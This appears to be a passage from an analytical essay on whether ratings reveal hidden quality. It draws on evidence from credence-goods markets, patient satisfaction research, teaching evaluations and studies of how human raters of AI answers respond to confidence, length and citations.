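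Mimra and colleagues gave buyers better information than star ratings in an earlier market of the same type. In some sessions, each buyer could see every other buyer's history with every expert, including the prices and whether the treatment had worked. When experts competed on price, overcharging was higher with these public histories than when buyers knew only their own. The researchers attribute this to buyers seeking low prices, which left experts with less to gain from a reputation for good treatment.

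Luck makes outcomes even harder to learn from. In a preliminary draft, *Uncertainty and Reputation Effects in Credence Goods Markets*, Schniter, Tracy and Zíka (2021) tested one market in which the expert's diagnosis was correct only three-quarters of the time and another in which the treatment worked only two-thirds of the time. Ratings did not improve efficiency in either market. When the more expensive treatment failed through bad luck, buyers tended to give the expert a bad rating. When they bought that treatment without needing it and the diagnosis might have been an honest mistake, they most often said they were satisfied. Real medicine involves both kinds of uncertainty, so the favorable result from Angerer and colleagues may not hold there.

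### The same explanations for a uniformly polite AI system

Visible and hidden quality could go together among repairers because they share a cause. Kerschbamer and colleagues suggest personality, since people who score high on a trait psychologists call honesty-humility cheat less and tend to be more agreeable. A conscientious repairer might similarly answer emails promptly and write honest bills. Competence may be another shared cause, since Rasch and Waibel found that more competent garages had less incentive to overcharge.

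This explanation fails, at least for politeness, when an AI system is equally polite in every answer. Such a system is as courteous when it is wrong about lithium as when it is right, so its courtesy can't help a rater choose between answers. In the same way, friendliness couldn't help anyone choose a repair shop in Berlin if every shop were equally friendly. Developers can also train a model to be warmer without making it more accurate, whereas a repairer's manner comes at least partly from his character.

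Some visible features may share a cause with accuracy. A more capable model probably writes more clearly and gets more facts right. Suppose one model writes clearly and is correct 90% of the time, another writes confusingly and is correct 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. On questions where exactly one model is correct, a rater who always picks the clearer answer will be right about 86% of the time, even without knowing the subject.

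Now suppose that both answers come from the clear model, and that its wrong answers are as clear as its right ones. In 18% of pairs exactly one answer is correct, and the rater can only guess which. Clarity is a good sign of which of these two models is more accurate, but it doesn't help a rater choose between two answers from the same model. Leaderboards compare different models, so they can benefit from the correlation between clarity and accuracy, although it probably weakens as all the leading models come to write well. Clarity is less useful in training, because developers often collect choices between two answers from the same model. The Berlin experiment compared different shops and doesn't show that a customer can tell which of one shop's bills are honest, so it supports only the comparison between models.

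Repeat custom also works differently for chatbots. A mechanic can decide to treat a regular customer well, but a chatbot doesn't normally answer carefully today so that the man with the sore back will return tomorrow. The company that trains it does want him to return. If he does so because the answer spared him a phone call, the company is in the same position as the Californian inspectors, whose customers came back for a pass. Companies have other reasons to care about accuracy, such as lawsuits, bad publicity and professional clients who check the work, but these don't depend on the man's rating.

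Partial outcomes are the most promising of the three explanations for AI answers, because they don't require the system to have a character or a motive. A user who follows instructions for connecting a printer soon knows whether it prints, and a polite manner won't make up for a failure. But the user has to rate the advice after trying it, as the buyers in Angerer and colleagues' market did. The outcome also has to reveal the error that matters, and the man couldn't judge his lithium level by whether his back pain eased. Patients who rate their doctors have a similar difficulty, since feeling better doesn't show that the diagnosis was right.

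## Patient satisfaction and the quality of care

Health care offers far more evidence on this question than computer repair does, because hospitals routinely survey patients and keep records of their treatment. Researchers have compared patients' ratings with these records for decades, and their results seem to conflict. In some studies, patients who gave high ratings received no better treatment than others, or were more likely to die. In others, hospitals with higher ratings had fewer deaths and complications.

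### Technical and interpersonal care

Avedis Donabedian, whose work shaped the study of health care quality, distinguished technical care (whether the diagnosis is right and the treatment suits it) from interpersonal care (whether the doctor listens, explains and shows respect). As *Patient Satisfaction with Primary Health Care*, a study from Ghana, summarizes his wider model, both belong to the process of care, which comes between structure (such as the clinic's facilities) and outcome (such as recovery). According to *Determinants of patient satisfaction with outpatient health services*, an Ethiopian hospital study, Donabedian considered satisfaction one of the aims of care and thought it could also improve results, because satisfied patients are more likely to follow advice.

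The distinction between technical and interpersonal care is close to the one between hidden and visible quality, but not identical. A patient may never find out that a nurse gossiped about him, which is a failure of interpersonal care, but he will certainly notice a technical failure such as a nurse needing five attempts to find a vein.

Surveys can ask patients to judge their care ("How satisfied were you with your care?") or to report what happened ("Did the nurse explain what your medicine was for?"). Researchers usually call the first satisfaction and the second patient experience, although many use the terms interchangeably. Satisfaction depends partly on what the patient expected. Trinh, Fortier and Kain (2019), in *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, give the example of two patients who have the same diagnosis and receive the same standard treatment, but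 may differ in satisfaction because one of them expected a different treatment.

Many surveys ask patients about things they cannot judge well. Wang, Haggerty and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Primary Health Care Performance from User Perspective in China*, looked at 65 studies that used questions written by the researchers themselves. Patients rated the staff's technical skill in 68% of these studies, but the doctor's listening skills and patience in only 6%. Wang and colleagues consider this a mistake because, in the research they cite, patients' views of technical quality correlate only weakly with medical records, but strongly with how well the doctor communicates and how trustworthy he seems.

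### High ratings for incomplete care

*Patients' global ratings of their health care* (Chang et al., 2006) compared ratings with records for 236 people aged 65 or older who were at risk of declining health and belonged to one of two American managed-care plans. The researchers checked 13 months of care against 207 quality indicators for 22 conditions, including pneumonia, heart disease and incontinence. The patients rated their care overall and answered separate questions about how well their doctors communicated. According to RAND (2006), the research organization that ran the project with the drug company Pfizer, the average rating was 9 out of 10, but patients received the recommended care only 55% of the time.

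Patients who reported better communication gave higher overall ratings, but patients who received better technical care did not give significantly higher ones. This result matters more than the two averages, because ratings could average 9 and still rank the quality of care perfectly if patients with better care gave slightly higher ratings. In a simple analysis, a sample of 236 would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.2 almost nine times in ten, so a strong link between technical care and ratings is unlikely. A weak link could have gone undetected, especially since ratings that average 9 leave little room for higher ones.

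The result makes sense because patients usually don't know when a doctor has failed to order a test that the guidelines recommend. Chang and colleagues studied only frail older people in managed care, but younger patients are unlikely to know the guidelines much better.

### Satisfaction and mortality

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national US survey of 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor in the past year. Its satisfaction score combined five questions. Four asked how often doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with the patient, and the fifth asked for an overall rating from 0 to 10. The study compared roughly the top quarter of patients with the bottom quarter, adjusting for differences in age, income, insurance, health and earlier use of care. In the following year, the most satisfied patients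 had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission, and their care cost 8.8% more.

For 36,428 of these people, the researchers also checked who had died over an average of 3.9 years. The most satisfied died at a 26% higher rate than the least satisfied (hazard ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.05–1.53). Since 3.8% of the whole group died, this is about one extra death per hundred people. Fenton and colleagues suggest that satisfied patients may receive more discretionary treatment (treatment with little or no medical benefit) and suffer from its side effects.

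Illness may instead explain both the satisfaction and the deaths. Seriously ill patients rely more on their doctors and may be more grateful to them, and they are more likely to die. Fenton and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. The most satisfied patients reported better health on average, and the hazard ratio rose to 1.44 when the researchers excluded people who had both poor self-rated health and at least three chronic diseases. But cancer was not among the eight chronic diseases they counted. Adjusting for earlier spending and prescriptions would account for some cancer cases, but it wouldn't distinguish very well between curable and fatal tumors.

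As a rough calculation, suppose an unrecorded illness tripled the death rate and affected 20% of the most satisfied patients but only 5% of the least satisfied. It would produce a hazard ratio of about 1.27 by itself, but that is a large difference for the study to have missed. Rates of 10% and 7% would produce a ratio of about 1.05, the lower end of the confidence interval, so a fairly small difference in hidden illness combined with chance variation in the sample could also account for the result.

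Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), in *Satisfied to Death*, a letter to the journal, asked whether the result was spurious and suggested several methodological reasons why it might be. Xu and colleagues (2014) reanalyzed data from the same survey in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*. Higher scores were associated with more deaths that good medical care can't prevent, but the association with preventable deaths was not significant. Hidden illness explains this pattern better than harmful care does, although there may have been too few preventable deaths to show an effect. Of the five questions, only the one about time spent with the patient had a significant association with mortality, and doctors plausibly spend more time with people who are dying.

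Xu and colleagues also found that more than half of the respondents moved to a different quartile of satisfaction scores within a year. Random changes like these would normally weaken an association, so they don't explain the result, but they make it harder to believe that one year's score identifies patients whose doctors overtreat them for years.

In *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction*, Hung, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used a later round of the survey to examine whether spending predicted later satisfaction. Among 10,157 adults, those who spent heavily on health care in 2010 had about three times the odds of high satisfaction in 2011, after adjustment for other factors. Fenton and colleagues had found that satisfied patients went on to spend more. If each predicts the other, both may stem from a lasting characteristic of the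 patient, such as an illness that needs regular treatment or a liking for doctors. The mortality result seems to be weak evidence that satisfaction is dangerous, but it is still a reason not to assume that satisfied patients are getting better care.

### When patients ask for a treatment

Suppose two people with ordinary colds ask for antibiotics, which don't work on the viruses that cause colds. One doctor writes a prescription and the other explains why she won't. Both patients recover within ten days. The first may well credit the pills and rate his doctor highly, while the second remembers that her doctor refused. The first patient can't tell that the treatment was unnecessary, just as a driver can't tell that a garage did a major repair when a minor one was enough.

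Fenton and colleagues review evidence that patients often request discretionary services of little or no benefit, that doctors frequently agree, and that agreeing is associated with higher satisfaction. Ratings can also discourage doctors from raising subjects that patients find unwelcome, such as drug abuse or failure to take medicine. In a more serious example from Trinh and colleagues, doctors who want to satisfy patients after surgery may prescribe too many opioids, which relieve pain effectively but can cause addiction and fatal overdoses.

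Fenton and colleagues also cite several studies in which patients stayed satisfied when doctors took their worries seriously without granting their requests. But this makes visits longer, whereas writing a prescription takes only a minute. Overtreatment may therefore be the quickest way for a busy doctor to earn a good rating, even if ratings don't necessarily favor it.

### Better-rated hospitals

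Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013), in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience*, reviewed 55 studies and found mostly positive associations. Trinh and colleagues give the breakdown as 77% positive, 22% absent and less than 1% negative. These must be percentages of individual results, because 1% of 55 studies is less than one. Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014), in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, reached a similarly favorable conclusion.

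Good communication could directly improve many of the outcomes in Doyle and colleagues' review, including taking medicine as prescribed, attending screening and patients' own ratings of their health. A doctor who explains things well could do better on all three without being better at diagnosis, which is consistent with Donabedian's point about following advice. The review reports only "some evidence" of a positive link for the technical quality of care and for adverse events, meaning harm that patients suffer during care.

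Comparisons between hospitals provide more direct evidence. American hospitals survey discharged patients about communication, help from staff, the hospital environment and their overall impression. The results of this standard survey, called HCAHPS, have been public since 2008. Trinh and colleagues summarize several studies of hospital ratings. Boulding and colleagues linked higher satisfaction to fewer readmissions. Sacks and colleagues found that hospitals with more satisfied patients had fewer deaths after surgery, including among patients who had complications. Tsai and colleagues found that patients who had major operations at better-rated hospitals cost Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, $2,698 less over 30 days, partly because fewer of them had to return.

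Other hospital comparisons are less favorable. *Elements of patient satisfaction* (Goodrich and Lazenby, 2022) describes a study by Kennedy and colleagues in which higher satisfaction was associated with lower mortality but not with fewer complications or readmissions. The most recent review, *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 studies of hospital care. Seven found that better patient experience was consistently linked to better safety, six found no link, and 17 had mixed results. None found that worse experience was linked to better safety. King and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low, and they all work for a charity that provides patient surveys, so their generally positive recommendations deserve some caution.

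Confounding is also a problem for the favorable evidence. Researchers can't randomly assign patients to be satisfied, so all these studies are observational. In Hung and colleagues' data, people in excellent general health had about six times the odds of high satisfaction of people in fair or poor health. A hospital with healthier patients could therefore have better ratings and fewer deaths even if its care were no better. Researchers adjust for differences in health, but their information is incomplete in the same way that makes the mortality result from Fenton and colleagues doubtful.

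### Comparing patients and comparing hospitals

Fenton and colleagues found that satisfied patients cost more, while Tsai and colleagues found that patients at well-rated hospitals cost less. Both can be right, because an association among patients can have the opposite sign from the association among hospitals. Here is an invented example with two hospitals, each with equal numbers of very ill and less ill patients:

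| Hospital | Patients | Average rating | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very ill | 9.5 | 6% |
| A | Less ill | 8.5 | 2% |
| B | Very ill | 8.0 | 9% |
| B | Less ill | 7.0 | 3% |

Hospital A is better than hospital B for both very ill patients and others. Its average rating is 9.0 and its death rate is 4%, compared with 7.5 and 6% at hospital B, so someone who picks the higher-rated hospital picks the better one. But in both hospitals, very ill patients get more attention and give higher ratings. A researcher who pools all the patients without knowing who was very ill will find that the quarter who gave the highest ratings died twice as often as the quarter who gave the lowest.

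Staffing may explain why hospitals with higher patient ratings also tend to be safer. A ward with enough nurses can answer call bells sooner and is more likely to notice when a patient is getting worse. Goodrich and Lazenby report that hospitals with better working conditions for nurses had more satisfied patients in both the United States and Europe. King and colleagues review another study, in which patients gave lower ratings to hospitals where more nurses gave failing grades for safety. High ratings may help identify the better hospital, much as clear writing may help identify the better AI model, but they don't show whether a particular patient had the right operation.

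Hospital scores also average the ratings of many patients. Suppose that two patients' ratings of the same hospital correlate at only 0.05, and that the part they share correlates at 0.5 with the hospital's safety. One patient's rating would then correlate with safety at about 0.11, which many studies would miss. The average of ten ratings would correlate with safety at about 0.29, and the average of 300 at about 0.48.

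This is one reason to expect less from websites where patients review individual doctors. Many doctors have only a few reviews, written by patients who felt strongly enough to post one. Fenton and colleagues note that satisfaction ratings are often the only way such sites offer to compare physicians. The doctors' patients may also have less to go on than surgical patients do, since they usually can't feel, for instance, that their blood pressure is well controlled. Trinh and colleagues describe a study by Sequist and colleagues of 373 practice sites and 119 primary care physicians, which found no significant associations between patient experience and clinical outcomes. The study used surveys, which reach a broader range of patients than review sites do, so its result is discouraging for the sites.

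### Outcomes that patients notice

Patients give lower ratings when something visibly goes wrong. In a study by Kemp and colleagues, reviewed by King and colleagues, patients whose records showed at least one adverse event in hospital rated their doctors, nurses and overall care lower. A surgical study summarized in Monash Health's *Patient experience & quality of care* (2023) also found lower satisfaction among patients who had complications or had to return to hospital within 30 days. Patients can notice an infection without being able to judge the surgeon's technique. Chang and colleagues mostly measured failures to provide recommended care, which gave patients no comparable sign that something was wrong.

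Visible outcomes also depend on luck, but bad luck partly averages out across a hospital's patients if researchers adjust for how ill the patients were to begin with. Another study in King and colleagues' review found that adverse events after surgery made little difference to patients' experience.

Tying pay to patient ratings can weaken the connection between ratings and quality. In research that Fenton and colleagues cite, doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for acute low back pain. The scans may have pleased patients but were of little medical use. Medicare has also tied part of hospitals' pay to patient surveys since October 2012. The survey made up 30% of a hospital's score in the payment program in fiscal 2014, according to Hays (2016), and 25% by 2018, according to Trinh and colleagues. Hospitals' ratings have risen since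 they were first published, but Trinh and colleagues say it is unclear whether patients are more satisfied or hospitals have learned to manage the survey. Findings from before these payments began may therefore no longer hold.

### Questions that patients can answer

Patients can reliably report what they experienced and could recognize at the time, such as how long they waited, whether somebody came when they called and whether they were still in pain. Wang and colleagues regard patients as the best judges of communication, respect and their own part in decisions. Medical records are not a good substitute for patients' answers on these subjects.

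A patient can say whether the nurse explained his medicine, but not whether the explanation was correct. A nurse who wrongly tells a man on lithium that ibuprofen is fine would get the same "yes" as one who warns him about it. King and colleagues describe one study in which satisfaction with pain control and with getting help correlated with hospitals' safety records, while satisfaction with explanations of medicines and with discharge information did not. This is only one study, but it is consistent with the idea that patients judge help better than they judge information.

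More specific questions don't completely solve the problem. King and colleagues suggest that they may detect links with safety better than overall ratings, since all six studies that found no link used only overall measures. But five of the seven studies with consistently positive results also used only overall measures. Researchers who test many specific questions are also more likely to find at least one link by chance. Four of the five questions in Fenton and colleagues' score were about specific experiences too, so the wording alone doesn't separate the favorable studies from the unfavorable ones.

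Patients' general impressions of a doctor also influence their answers to specific questions. Fiscella, Franks and colleagues (2007) note that patients tend to rate their doctors as a whole, so scores for quite different behaviors correlate strongly. Someone who likes her doctor may answer "always" when asked how often he listened carefully, without thinking back over each visit. Her general impression is less likely to affect her answer to a question about one event, such as whether he examined her knee on Tuesday.

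Patients generally can't tell whether the diagnosis was right, whether an operation was necessary or whether the doctor left out a recommended test. If they are asked anyway, they will usually answer, and their answers will probably reflect how the doctor communicated. Chang and colleagues recommend asking patients for their own evaluations and assessing technical quality separately, which they did in their study by reviewing medical records.

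## Signs of expertise and the feeling of understanding

Patients who can't judge a diagnosis often judge the doctor's manner instead, which is sometimes reasonable. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks when a layperson can justifiably trust one expert over another. He traces the question to Plato, whose Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from an impostor. In Goldman's version, a novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other. He has no opinions in their field, or none he trusts enough to use, and he can't become an expert before he has to decide. The man choosing between two answers about lithium is in roughly this position, except that he is comparing two texts instead of two people.

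### A novice and two experts

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice can judge an argument directly if he can assess its premises and see that they support the conclusion. Usually he can't, because many premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people in the field can tell whether they are true. But if one expert rebuts every objection and the other never manages to, the novice can infer indirectly that the first probably knows more, even though he can't tell whether any particular rebuttal is sound. Goldman is warier of quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing the subject. Raters of AI answers usually have no back-and-forth to judge, because they see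 either a single answer or two answers that don't normally respond to each other.

Agreement from other experts adds evidence only if they would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Let H be some claim, and suppose that experts X and Y both believe it. Together, their beliefs multiply the odds of H by

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, and H) / P(Y believes H | X does, and not H)]

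The first bracket measures how much evidence X's opinion provides alone. If Y repeats everything X says, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the percentage doesn't depend on whether X is right. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers, who add nothing to the guru's credibility however many there are.

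Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle seems too strong in some cases. If the followers chose their guru after comparing him with several rivals, the size of his following is some evidence that he is reliable, even if they now merely repeat him. For AI answers, though, Goldman's worry seems justified. A user can get a second opinion from another chatbot in seconds, but chatbots learn from much the same text, and the votes of the nine AI judges in Kohli's experiment were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

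Credentials record a kind of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners consider basic. Published exam and benchmark scores are a rough equivalent for AI systems. However, these scores describe the system rather than the answer, and raters in a blind comparison cannot see which system wrote which answer.

An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites 1999 research by Friedberg and colleagues on reports about new cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of reports with drug company sponsors. A reader who knows the sponsor can use that information without knowing oncology. But interests help a novice choose between two experts only if the experts' interests differ. When raters compare answers from two versions of a chatbot, the developer's interest in having users come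 back is a reason to be wary of both answers, but not to prefer either.

Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence of expertise. Novices can use it even if they couldn't judge the expert's claims when they were made, because a claim can be esoteric at one time and obvious at another. When he wrote, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the street there will be able to check on that day. A person who keeps getting such things right must know something, especially when there were thousands of ways to be wrong. The novice can then extend some trust to people whom a proven expert has trained or recommends.

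Judging a source by its track record works much less well for credence qualities, because they may never become obvious. A rater who sees one answer from an unnamed system also has no record to consult. In the usual rating task, the rater has only the text of the argument and must judge it without knowing the subject.

Even a novice with all five kinds of evidence needs some knowledge to use them. For example, a novice needs a little familiarity with medicine to tell which medical credentials are serious or whether a rebuttal has answered the objection. Philosophers disagree about how far this undermines Goldman's project. For ratings, it is enough to ask a narrower question: how much more often does a given sign accompany correct answers than wrong ones?

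### Cheap signs and costly signs

A sign is costly to fake if an ignorant author needs much more effort to produce it than a competent one does. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out the economics for education. Suppose a degree raises a person's lifetime earnings by *b*, and that earning it costs an able student *c*₁ and a less able student *c*₂, counting effort as well as money. If

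*c*₁ < *b* < *c*₂

only the able student will get the degree, and employers can use it to recognize ability even if the courses taught nothing useful. If both costs are below *b*, both students get the degree, and employers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

A long run of correct eclipse predictions is extremely hard to fake, while a confident tone, technical vocabulary and tidy headings take almost no effort. Citations are somewhere in between, because anyone can type a reference, but finding one that supports the claim takes work. If no reader opens the source, a bad reference is as useful to its author as a good one, so citations are hard to fake only when somebody is likely to check them.

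Suppose 70% of answers are correct, and 90% of correct answers but only 30% of wrong ones have a citation, because writers who haven't done the reading struggle to find one. An answer with a citation is then correct about 88% of the time. If software raises the share of wrong answers with a citation to 85%, that figure falls to about 71%.

Goldman mentions a similar argument by Scott Brewer about expert witnesses. Brewer points out that their demeanor is an especially poor guide where people pay well for demeanor itself, as they do in adversarial legal systems.

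### The Dr. Fox lecture

Teaching is a good setting for testing how signs of expertise that are easy to fake affect ratings. Students who rate a lecture lack the knowledge it is supposed to give them, and an exam can later measure how much they learned.

In the most famous experiment, which did not include an exam, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973, *The Doctor Fox Lecture*) hired an actor and introduced him to professional audiences as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on the application of mathematics to human behavior. They had coached him to give a warm, humorous lecture full of double talk, invented words and contradictory statements. The 55 people who heard him, live or on video, included psychiatrists, psychologists and educators. They gave significantly more favorable than unfavorable answers on a questionnaire, and the experiment became a standard argument against student ratings.

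The Dr. Fox study is weaker than its reputation suggests. The researchers didn't compare Dr. Fox with a lecturer who knew the subject, and they didn't measure learning. Much of the questionnaire was about delivery, such as whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject, and raters who said he did were correct. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, showed students the original film and again got favorable ratings. When asked, though, the students did not believe they had learned much. People can apparently enjoy an empty lecture without believing it taught them much, although a single overall rating would not separate enjoyment from perceived learning.

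Later experiments varied the lecturer's expressiveness and the amount of content separately, and tested the students. *Educational Seduction* (Abrami, Leventhal and Perry, 1982) reviewed them and found that expressiveness had a large effect on ratings and a small one on test scores, and that the reverse was true of content. These experiments are better evidence than the original lecture that ratings can depend more on delivery than on substance.

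### Feeling that one has learned

*Measuring Actual Learning versus Feeling of Learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching the same material in a Harvard physics course. In the passive version, an experienced instructor gave a polished lecture and solved sample problems. In the active version, students first tried the problems in small groups, and the instructor then explained the solutions. Students took one version, assigned at random, for the first topic and the other version for the second. After each class, they took a test and rated how much they felt they had learned. Active teaching raised test scores by about half a standard deviation and lowered students' feeling of learning by about as much.

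Struggling with a problem feels like not understanding it, whereas a clear lecture makes the material seem easy. Beginners also don't know enough to notice what they have failed to grasp. Similarly, a reader may feel less well informed by a chatbot's answer explaining that a drug's safety depends on the dose and on kidney function than by two smooth paragraphs of reassurance. This extrapolates from physics classes, where students judged their own learning rather than the truth of what they had heard.

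Many studies have separately tested whether ratings of whole courses track learning. In a typical study, many sections of one course take the same exam, and researchers correlate each section's average rating of its teacher with its average exam score. Cohen (1981), in *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement*, combined such studies and found an average correlation of 0.43. If ratings and scores are jointly normal, the better-rated of two teachers would then have the higher-scoring section about 64% of the time. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of Faculty's Teaching Effectiveness*, concluded that Cohen's result came from small studies and publication bias. In their reanalysis, ratings explained at most 1% of the variation in learning. This implies a correlation of at most 0.1, which would lower the 64% to at most about 53%.

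Defenders of student ratings fairly reply that a section's exam average depends on many things besides the teacher, including the students' initial ability. If teaching accounts for only a tenth of the variation between sections, even a perfect measure of teaching would correlate with exam averages at just 0.32. An observed correlation of 0.1 would then mean that ratings correlate with teaching itself at about 0.32. Marsh and Roche (1997), in *Making Students' Evaluations of Teaching Effectiveness Effective*, also argue that good questionnaires measure several distinct aspects of teaching, which a single overall score hides. Students are surely the best witnesses to some of these aspects, such as whether the teacher returned their work.

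The statistical reply has less force against Carrell and West (2010), who estimated each professor's own contribution in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* The US Air Force Academy assigns students at random to professors in its required courses, where every section has the same syllabus and exam. Students then take required follow-up courses, so Carrell and West could measure how well the first professor had prepared them. Professors tended to get higher ratings if their students did better in the first course, but lower ratings if their students did better in the follow-up courses.

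One explanation is that some professors teach to the exam, which students like, while others teach in a way that students find harder at first but that helps them more later. Carrell and West couldn't observe the teaching, and a military academy isn't a typical university. Still, the pattern resembles that of the Californian emission inspectors, whose customers rewarded them for passing cars. Students can see their grade in the current course, but the benefit in the next course comes after they have filled in the evaluation form.

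### Assertive answers and long ones

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) describes an early experiment on the tone of AI text. Models summarized news articles, described products and wrote how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound assertive or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of each text and another marked its errors. The researchers also marked errors in a subset of 300 examples for each type of error, as an estimate of the truth.

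Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive texts. They marked factual errors more often in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although Hosking and colleagues found fewer there. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, which the researchers note could mean either that people like assertive texts or that good texts seem assertive.

In a related test, crowdworkers saw a text that the model had written for a different request. They rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge the facts in absolute terms. Apparently, raters' overall impression of a text affects how they judge its accuracy, just as patients' liking for a doctor affects how they answer specific questions.

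The models in this experiment are now very old, and the researchers' annotations are not an unbiased standard. The hidden instructions also affected length as well as tone, and the cautious texts, which tended to be shorter, contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The result is therefore good evidence that crowdworkers' error counts were misleading, but weaker evidence that confident wording alone was the cause.

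Length has a similar effect on confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people answering multiple-choice and short-answer questions overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' default explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. In an account by UC Irvine (2025), his university, Steyvers distinguishes the calibration gap, which is the difference between what a model knows and what people think it knows, from the discrimination gap, which concerns how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

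Poor discrimination between right and wrong answers is a more serious problem for ratings than overconfidence, because being equally overconfident about every answer wouldn't change how raters rank them. Length can change the ranking, because it gives the longer answer an advantage even when it is wrong.

Raters don't necessarily intend to reward length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what people say they want with what they reward. They used PRISM, one of the collections in which Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings. Its 1,396 participants first scored how important various qualities of an AI answer were to them. Being "factual and informative" averaged 89 out of 100, and the survey didn't mention length. The participants then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Among answers to the same prompt, each standard deviation of extra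 length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, even after adjustment for which model wrote the answer. None of the other eleven features had a stronger association with ratings.

Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual. On average, those who prioritized a quality didn't give significantly more weight to the text features Chen and colleagues had chosen to represent it, but they did favor models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality. Someone who says she wants facts may therefore sincerely reward answers that look factual to her and to people like her.

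This study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the longer answers were better. The median answer had only 57 words, so another sentence or two may well have been useful. When participants compared two answers from the same model later in a conversation, a standard deviation of extra length added only 1.8 points.

### Citations and whether they support the claim

Citations should be a better sign than length, because a reader can open the source. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from chatbots with web search. They added features such as length and the number of citations to the Bradley–Terry model, much as leaderboards do to adjust for style. The coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for citations. In an otherwise even match, an answer one unit ahead in length on the study's normalized scale would win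 about 58% of the time, and one a unit ahead in citations would win about 55% of the time.

For roughly 800 conversations, the researchers also used a language model to compare each cited page with the claim it was supposed to support. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. If voters had routinely opened the sources, the irrelevant citations should have counted for much less than the supporting ones.

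Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational. An answer with more claims tends to have more citations of every kind, so voters may partly have been rewarding the extra content. Three expert annotators who judged 100 of the pairs agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% expected by chance, so the votes weren't random. But the experts and users could have agreed this often even if both groups ignored the sources.

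Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found a different pattern among researchers who had access to the cited papers. In 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, one standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. One standard deviation more diversity raised it by 1.8 points. They measured diversity by the entropy

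−Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2, and one that cites two papers four times each scores only 1, despite having twice as many citations. The researchers seem to have disliked this kind of repetition. A much smaller set of 169 comparisons by annotators with PhD-level training gave consistent results. These annotators also penalized answers whose citations in the text didn't match the reference list, a flaw that anyone can spot without opening a paper.

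The contrast with Search Arena fits the idea that people are less impressed by citations they can check. But the two studies differ in their questions, participants and statistical controls, and people with access to a paper may not have read it. Hou and colleagues also tested four AI judges on the same pairs. The judges had no access to the sources, and they favored diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points.

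Even raters with some research training can apparently mistake signs of expertise for quality. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics in communication technology evaluated answers from four chatbots in three rounds. They tended to value dense answers and large numbers of references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They also blurred the criteria they were given, for instance by treating correctness as a matter of depth. One prompt in the last round asked about a UNESCO charter that didn't exist. Gemini correctly said so but then listed changes the charter had supposedly made, and none of the evaluators reported the problem. Because the study had only three evaluators, it provides useful examples of these errors but can't show how common they are.

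### When fluency and detail carry information

Readers have reason to consider fluency and detail. Before language models, someone who read a fluent page on how the kidneys handle lithium, with plausible doses and the right technical terms, could reasonably infer that a doctor or pharmacist had written it. Few other people could have, and hardly any would have bothered. The reader didn't need to follow the pharmacology, because the author's competence was the best explanation of the text. Goldman allows a novice to make the same kind of inference from an expert's performance in a debate.

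An expert style is still some evidence that AI text is accurate, though weaker evidence than it is for human writing. A model that has learned how pharmacologists write has also learned much of what they know. When Hosking and colleagues marked errors themselves, they found fewer factual errors in the more complex texts, a difference the crowdworkers didn't notice.

Signs of expertise stop being evidence of knowledge when an author can produce them just as easily without it. A language model can write a well-organized paragraph about two drugs without knowing whether they interact. This problem is worst for obscure questions, where the model may have learned the style from thousands of texts but never seen the relevant fact. It grows when developers train models on ratings that reward the style.

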